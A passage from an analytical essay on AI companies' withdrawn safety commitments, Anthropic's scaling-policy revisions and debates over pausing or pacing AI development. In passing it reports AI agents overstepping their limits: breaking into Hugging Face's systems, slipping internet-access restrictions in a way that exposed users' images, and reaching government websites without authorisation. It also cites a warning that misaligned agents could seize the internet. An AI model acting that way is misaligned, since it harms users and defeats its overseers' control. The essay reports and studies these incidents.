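| AI oversight in charter | 3.73% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Misinformation assessment | 9.26% | 19.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Data-use report | 12.21% | 25.8% | 30.9% | 37.6% |

The last column, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, is best read as an upper estimate because it assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares, including people other than the founders, voted all of those shares against.

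Alphabet doesn't publish how its founders voted, but the totals strongly suggest that both opposed the data-use report. Only about 3.4 billion of all possible votes were in favour, abstaining or not cast. Brin has 3.6 billion votes and Page has 3.9 billion, so both must have voted against the report if neither split his votes.

Glass Lewis puts the Meta founder's share of the voting power at 60.8%. The proposal for a data-use report received 10.2% of the vote at Meta, or 26% if the founder's votes are excluded, assuming they were all cast against it. The adjusted figure for Alphabet is almost the same.

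### What a low vote says about the board's reasons

Alphabet's shareholder proposals were going to fail because the founders opposed them, whether or not the board's reasons were sincere. Their failure is therefore not evidence of whether the board was sincere. The corrected percentages are more informative, but they measure what investors thought of the proposals, not of the board's reasons.

In 2024, EdenTree Investment Management announced that it would vote for the earlier charter proposal because the proposal would "codify AI oversight already being performed" by the committee, according to a database kept by PRI, a network of investors. EdenTree accepted the board's factual claim and still supported the proposal. Other investors may have doubted the claim and voted no for unrelated reasons. Some may not have considered the claim at all, since Alphabet counts a signed proxy card with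 no instructions as a vote against every shareholder proposal.

Poor drafting can also reduce support for a proposal. The charter proposal named the Audit Committee just after Alphabet had moved legal, policy and reputational risks to another committee, so an investor who wanted a charter to cover AI could reasonably have objected to the choice of charter. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees. Either explanation would help to account for why support fell by half between 2024 and 2026, although the board had weakened the charter in the meantime. The misinformation proposal was flawed because its operative sentence referred to false information "on the platform" without mentioning AI or specifying which of Alphabet's many products this covered.

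Investors seem to have disregarded the sponsor's politics when a proposal concerned a business risk they recognised. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, sponsored the proposal for a data-use report and filled its supporting statement with complaints about Google's record on privacy and its ties to intelligence agencies. The proposal still won more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet. Two other proposals from conservative groups, on viewpoint diversity and politicised content moderation, got about 0.2% support each.

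Shareholders mostly weigh losses to the company or to their own portfolios, so their votes against a safety measure are some evidence that it is a poor use of the company's money, but much weaker evidence that it would not make AI safer.

Shareholders could test Alphabet's board by resubmitting the charter proposal with the right committee named, but the board can exclude the corrected version without having to say what is wrong with it. SEC rules let a company leave out a proposal if a similar one received less than 5% of the vote in the previous three years, and the founders' votes count towards that figure. At the 2026 turnout, a proposal would have needed nearly 13% of the other votes to reach 5%, and the charter proposal got about 9% of them.

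## Safety commitments that companies withdrew

When a company withdraws a safety commitment, outsiders can compare its reasons with what it wrote when it made the commitment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has left the fullest record. It published nine versions of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. In the fifth version, it withdrew a promise to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind.

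### The promise to pause

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) made a "public commitment to a concrete framework" that would "evolve over time". The framework dealt with catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by an AI model. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the last. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If Anthropic could build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level, it would pause training or delay release until it had them.

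In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and described the policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting".

The 2023 policy had an exception, which got much less attention. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had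 become, and press the US government to regulate them.

With the wider exception in place, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026.

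| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause or delay, unless the exception applies | Delay only in two defined situations |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risks | Threshold removed |
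| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not listed |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months |
| Full outside review | Not required | Required if a report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted |

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

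In an appendix on competitors, the company still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and the delay then lasts until the company's own precautions are as good as theirs. The appendix doesn't require a delay if several developers are similarly advanced and one of them is careless.

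Under the old exception, if Anthropic had reached a dangerous threshold first, with a careless rival a year behind, it would have had to wait for its safeguards, because no rival had passed the threshold or was about to. Under the appendix, Anthropic may go ahead in the same situation if it thinks a year counts as "soon". Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if rivals are strict or far behind.

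The new reports are a real addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and must explain whether the benefits of its systems justify the risks. If the company's case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. The report must then also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

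### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic published two explanations on the same day, with different emphases. In the policy itself, it attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

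In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The complaint about ambiguity is well supported. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had also raised the problem before using it to justify the rewrite. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective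 than we would like".

However, unclear results don't explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its commitment to pause. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Unclear results made it harder to convince governments and other companies, but a company can pause without convincing anyone else.

Williams and Freund report another argument that connects the two better. Crossing a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Unclear test results make it easier to give in to that incentive.

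Anthropic wrote that discussions of AI safety had gained little traction at the federal level, though it credited policies like its own with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would be required to match the safeguards it had in mind for its most dangerous models, but these laws don't require that. They mostly require developers to publish plans for managing risk.

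The remaining reason, that one company can't meet the higher levels alone, doesn't by itself justify dropping the 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic may be unable to build a safeguard, but it can always stop training. The promise was written for exactly the case in which safeguards fell behind, so the difficulty of building them is a reason to expect a pause. To justify dropping the promise, Anthropic has to argue that a pause would do more harm than good, and that argument rests on competition.

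The company was more direct about competition in its statements to the press. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and the Wall Street Journal reported the change as a response to competitive pressure. Both accounts are consistent with the policy's introduction. The post gives a different impression because the three pressures it lists are measurement, politics and feasibility, with no mention of rivals.

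### The RAND report and the cost of the previous level

To illustrate how hard the higher levels would be, Anthropic cited a 2024 report from the research institute RAND on preventing the theft of model weights. The report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels. The fifth, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

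The quotation represents the report fairly. In June 2024, the trade publication SecurityWeek quoted a similar passage, which said that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was not feasible. But the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below SL5, and RAND's conclusion about SL5 does not show that SL4 is infeasible.

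SL4 is difficult. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. Anthropic could also answer that its most dangerous future models might have needed SL5, which is possible. But it had never defined those levels, so it would be saying that it could not meet requirements it had not written.

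RAND's conclusion may also become outdated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the fifth level into detailed requirements for data centres, although a written standard doesn't prove that anyone can meet it.

The best evidence on cost comes from ASL-3, the level Anthropic activated in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that it had done so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It added that this "may not remain true" for higher levels, but gave no cost estimate for any of them.

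Even the ASL-3 result needs a qualification, because the reasonable cost was for a security standard that Anthropic had relaxed that same month. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained, sensibly, that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger.

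### Whether the old policy was binding

Critics object more to how Anthropic had presented the promise than to its decision to drop it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some of the evidence. When someone complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

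After the change, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Every version of the policy allowed for revision. But a reader in 2023 would naturally have expected Anthropic to revise its tests and safeguards while keeping the rule connecting them, and the company does not seem to have done much to correct that impression.

Mowshowitz also complained that the company had changed requirements when they became inconvenient. The October 2024 log provides some evidence for this. In it, Anthropic admitted several lapses, including completing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and designing some tests without the required safety margin for future improvements. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the specific margin. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and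 that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Not all the changes weakened the policy, since Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Several critics had expected a retreat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, had called the policy empty, and others had predicted that competition would weaken it. Anthropic's own account supports them in part. In its February post, the company said it had recognised when it wrote the original policy in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, governments would see the danger and help. The new information since 2023 was that this help had not arrived.

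When Anthropic repeated the promise in March 2025, it could have added that the promise depended on governments acting. By then, the RAND report had been public for months, and a federal administration less friendly to AI regulation had been in office since January.

Defenders of these withdrawals argue that admitting a promise is unworkable is better than pretending to keep it. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, and outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a rule. Williams and Freund prefer the open rewrite to two alternatives in which Anthropic kept the promise. Pausing would have made it fall behind. If it had used the exception instead, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little danger even if they added a lot.

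Many critics accept part of this defence. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made it. A company can be right to withdraw a promise it made carelessly, but readers who relied on that promise have good reason to trust its next one less.

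Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable after studying the details. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw less to lose than some critics did, and they valued the reports and the roadmap. But they also thought that dropping the commitment to pause made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that other companies might copy the retreat without the added transparency. Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on rivals. It could have set a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Competition does not explain why it did neither, since both would be a small burden compared with a pause.

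### The new policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so. This addition creates no duty, since any company is free to pause. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

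Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026), the newest, requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public report. But it now guarantees the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees, instead of to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

Anthropic had more trouble defining when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. The test in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic had replaced this test with two conditions, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to,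 and the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons.

Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a single year brings about that much. A company whose researchers have become twice as productive doesn't necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

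The July text also says that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect research that keeps speeding itself up, and that steady progress might stay steady. A suspicious reader might instead take this rule as a way of avoiding the threshold.

Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the declaration appeared on November 10 in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share offering. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

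The evidence had been close to the threshold for some time. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concluded from the investigation's published findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold.

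This dispute strongly supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds. Well-informed people with a lot of data could not agree on whether a number was above or below two. But rewriting the policy did not solve the problem, because the new version uses the same threshold to trigger its most ambitious plans and its mandatory outside review.

The declaration is weak evidence that the rewrite made Anthropic more honest. The argument about incentives predicts that the company would become more candid once crossing a threshold no longer threatened it with a pause, and the declaration fits that prediction. However, a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts, and those reasons would have existed under the old policy too.

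Under version 3.4, if the threshold is met, Anthropic commits to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards, and write reports subject to outside review. The policy does not require a pause. The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and meeting it would have required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready, pause, or invoke the policy's exception. So the situation the 2023 promise was meant for may have arrived less than nine months after Anthropic withdrew the promise.

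Anthropic has met some of its replacement goals. It had launched its planned security research projects by April. It had also aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that would match the combined efforts of outside hackers in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but it named a date and a standard of comparison in advance.

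Outside review has produced a published disagreement, which a report written by Anthropic alone could not have done, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason to withhold research methods, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to say where redactions mattered to those conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

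### OpenAI and Google

Other companies have explained much less. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. It created a team for this work and dissolved it in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share.

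OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the pledge. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated it as a commitment to use at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. The new commitment could involve more computing, if it means 20% of everything OpenAI now has, but it could also count routine work the company would have had to do anyway, such as filtering harmful requests. Altman presented it as the same promise and so gave no reason for the change.

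Cost would be a poor excuse for breaking the original version of the commitment. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had in mid-2023 is only 0.7% of what it has in mid-2026. The commitment's four-year period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish figures showing how much computing power it has put toward it.

OpenAI explained more when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier. Under either exception,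 the company may relax a safeguard only in response to a rival's conduct and must say that it has done so.

The revision also removed persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs, from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. These measures deal with misuse after a model is available, so they don't replace the framework's earlier test of how persuasive a model is before release.

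In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to pursue certain applications of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was part of the AI principles it wrote in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In a post about the update, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

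This is a serious argument for letting a company work on weapons, and many people who value democracy would accept it. It is a much weaker argument for dropping the surveillance pledge, which only ruled out surveillance that breached accepted norms. Google could have removed the weapons pledge and kept the surveillance one.

### Testing a withdrawal

Outsiders can ask whether the stated reason explains everything the company removed, whether the company already had that reason when it made the promise, and whether the new text requires the company to do anything.

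| Withdrawal | Reason covers everything removed? | Reason available at the time? | New text binds the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause | Most of it | Largely; the lack of government help was new | On reports and reviews, but rarely on whether to proceed |
| OpenAI's 20% | No reason given | – | Too vague to check without figures |
| OpenAI's framework | Partly; testing for persuasion has no clear substitute | Largely | Yes, to announce adjustments |
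| Google's weapons pledge | Weapons, but not surveillance | Partly; rivalry between states had grown | Only to general principles |

Anthropic's competition argument explains why it dropped its commitment to pause and stopped promising to strengthen security unilaterally. It doesn't explain why the new policy omits radiological and nuclear weapons, or why it omits cyber operations, which the old policy had not formally listed but had kept under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic, but it could have briefly stated that reason. The omission of cyber operations looks worse since July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unexplained removal may be an oversight, but a company that rewrites a whole policy can also use one good reason to draw attention away from several other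 changes.

A reason that was available from the start can still be sound, because companies sometimes make promises they should not have made. But an old reason can't explain why the company changed its mind when it did. Something else must have changed, such as how burdensome the promise was to keep, who was in charge or how likely the company was to have to act on it. For Anthropic, two plausible explanations are that the government help it hoped for did not come and that it was approaching thresholds that would have required expensive action. These fit together, because the lack of help mattered more as the thresholds came closer, and both may well have been operative reasons.

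The new Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the trust. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy's appendix still promises a delay in some circumstances, but Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough for that promise to apply. Outsiders can check the procedural duties much more easily, because they can see whether a risk report appeared within six months, whether an independent reviewer published an assessment, and whether the company disclosed its redactions.

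## Reasons given for not pausing or capping AI development

Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause applied only to Anthropic. In March 2023, six months before Anthropic made it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if developers didn't agree quickly. No leading developer announced a pause.

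### The refusals of 2023 as predictions

Opponents of the proposed six-month pause mostly made predictions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it would simply benefit China. Bill Gates told Reuters he didn't understand who would stop or whether every country would agree to stop. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argued that nobody could realistically stop every team unless governments intervened, and that better models would help people in education and health care. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter calling for the pause lacked technical detail about where to pause, and added that his company wasn't training GPT-5.

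Nobody knows whether rivals would have kept going, because no developer stopped first. Elon Musk's behaviour is weak evidence that they would have, since he signed the letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. It seems that even someone who wanted a pause would not hold back alone. But the signatories had asked everyone to stop at once, and Musk's conduct doesn't show that he would have broken a joint agreement.

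The prediction about China depends on how far ahead American developers are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If Chinese developers had kept up their speed, a six-month stop would have used up at least half of a lead that size. But they might have slowed down too, to the extent that they learn from American models. Negotiators could test the prediction by offering China a joint slowdown, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He proposes that American companies pause research first to show that they are serious, and resume as slowly as they safely can if China refuses to deal.

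The claim that nobody could verify a pause is now partly wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and it has since begun working with them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Evaluators with that access could probably tell whether a company was doing a large training run, so willing American companies could now check on each other through a third party. There is no sign of similar access in China.

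The claim about lost benefits is true almost by definition, because a delay postpones whatever the delayed models would have done, so the dispute is about how large the loss would be. Suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, unless a catastrophe destroyed them all. A one-year delay would lose 1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. People who expect to die during that year could reasonably demand a larger reduction. Ng wanted people to weigh AI's value against "realistic" risks, which suggests that he and the signatories disagreed mainly about how likely the harm was.

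Amodei gave another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a decent argument for saving a pause until later, and it explains why someone might consistently refuse one in 2023 and agree to one in 2026. But the signatories also hoped to use the six months to write shared safety rules and set up better government oversight, and neither task required a more capable model. Since Amodei gave this reason three years later, it is also poor evidence of why developers refused at the time.

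### The change of September 2026

OpenAI was the first to speak more favourably of a slowdown. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company halted training of an advanced model in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. On September 9, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's summary, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

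In an essay published on September 12, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed evaluators inside companies, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with governments such as China's. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

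Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had disagreed two days earlier.

These endorsements are what one would expect from developers who had refused in 2023 because their rivals would continue, since a joint slowdown removes that objection. But they endorsed only a general idea, with no number or date attached, and each company's agreement depended on what the others did, so agreeing required very little of them.

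Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an obvious reason to like a rule that slows everyone, and Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But OpenAI, which Karpf described as losing to Anthropic, also agreed, and a company that is behind has its own reason to want the leader slowed. If companies have a motive to support a slowdown whether they are ahead or behind, a company's position in the race is weak evidence about its sincerity.

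### A six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first two date from 2023. All three are mainly reasons why a stop would be undesirable. Only the first bears on feasibility, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, so he apparently thinks at least one company could stop.

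In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks for its next model. He wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

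The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the announced delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The project expected a larger effect from Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If that rule lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the project estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

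Two to three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead over China. If the loss grew in proportion to the delay, putting off pretraining for six months instead of six weeks would use up only 9 to 13 days of that lead. The loss would probably grow faster than that, because research would increasingly suffer from the lack of a new model. Even so, fear of China does not seem to explain why Anthropic chose six weeks and not twelve. Competition with other American companies explains it much better, since a company that releases its model three months late may lose customers even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states may still be a sound reason not to halt all research, but it is a weak reason to keep this kind of delay short.

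A fair assessment of the delay would consider security improvements as well as how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. A company that improves its security before training a model makes the model harder to steal, which reduces risk even if the model arrives on nearly the same day. Anthropic has not published what it fixed during the six weeks, so outsiders can't yet say how much it gained.

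A costly delay is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, but a company that mainly wanted to look responsible during a share offering might also accept a six-week delay, and would certainly publicise it. If 60% of companies sincerely worried about the danger would announce such a delay, and 40% of those that wanted good publicity would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a reader's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 60%. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves, so part of the cost was an ordinary business expense. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That may be stronger evidence, because it lasts longer and helps the company's products less directly.

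OpenAI also pointed to a sacrifice it had made. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Almost any company would stop to fix such faults, whatever its views on the pace of AI development, so this pause is weaker evidence than a voluntary one would be.

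### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's objections

A slowdown needs something to measure, and on November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

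Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, but they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

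Loss has one advantage over the computing thresholds in laws such as SB 53. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model with the same number of calculations. Unlike a limit on calculations, a limit on loss would account for that improvement, at least when it is in pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article valuable and was "eager to collaborate on shared measures", but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. These objections are easier to check than those in most refusals of this kind because both companies published figures.

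He objected first that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The losses are OpenAI's, from a column by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
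|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, with scores that rise from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss.

Anthropic designed the index, so a test that relies on neither company is useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports one that uses open-weight models and a public index from the research group Epoch AI. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Kaplan was therefore right that a limit on loss misses a lot. But a strict limit could still cut the speed of progress by almost half if the result carried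 over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain. In that case, improvements that would have taken two years would take nearly four. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

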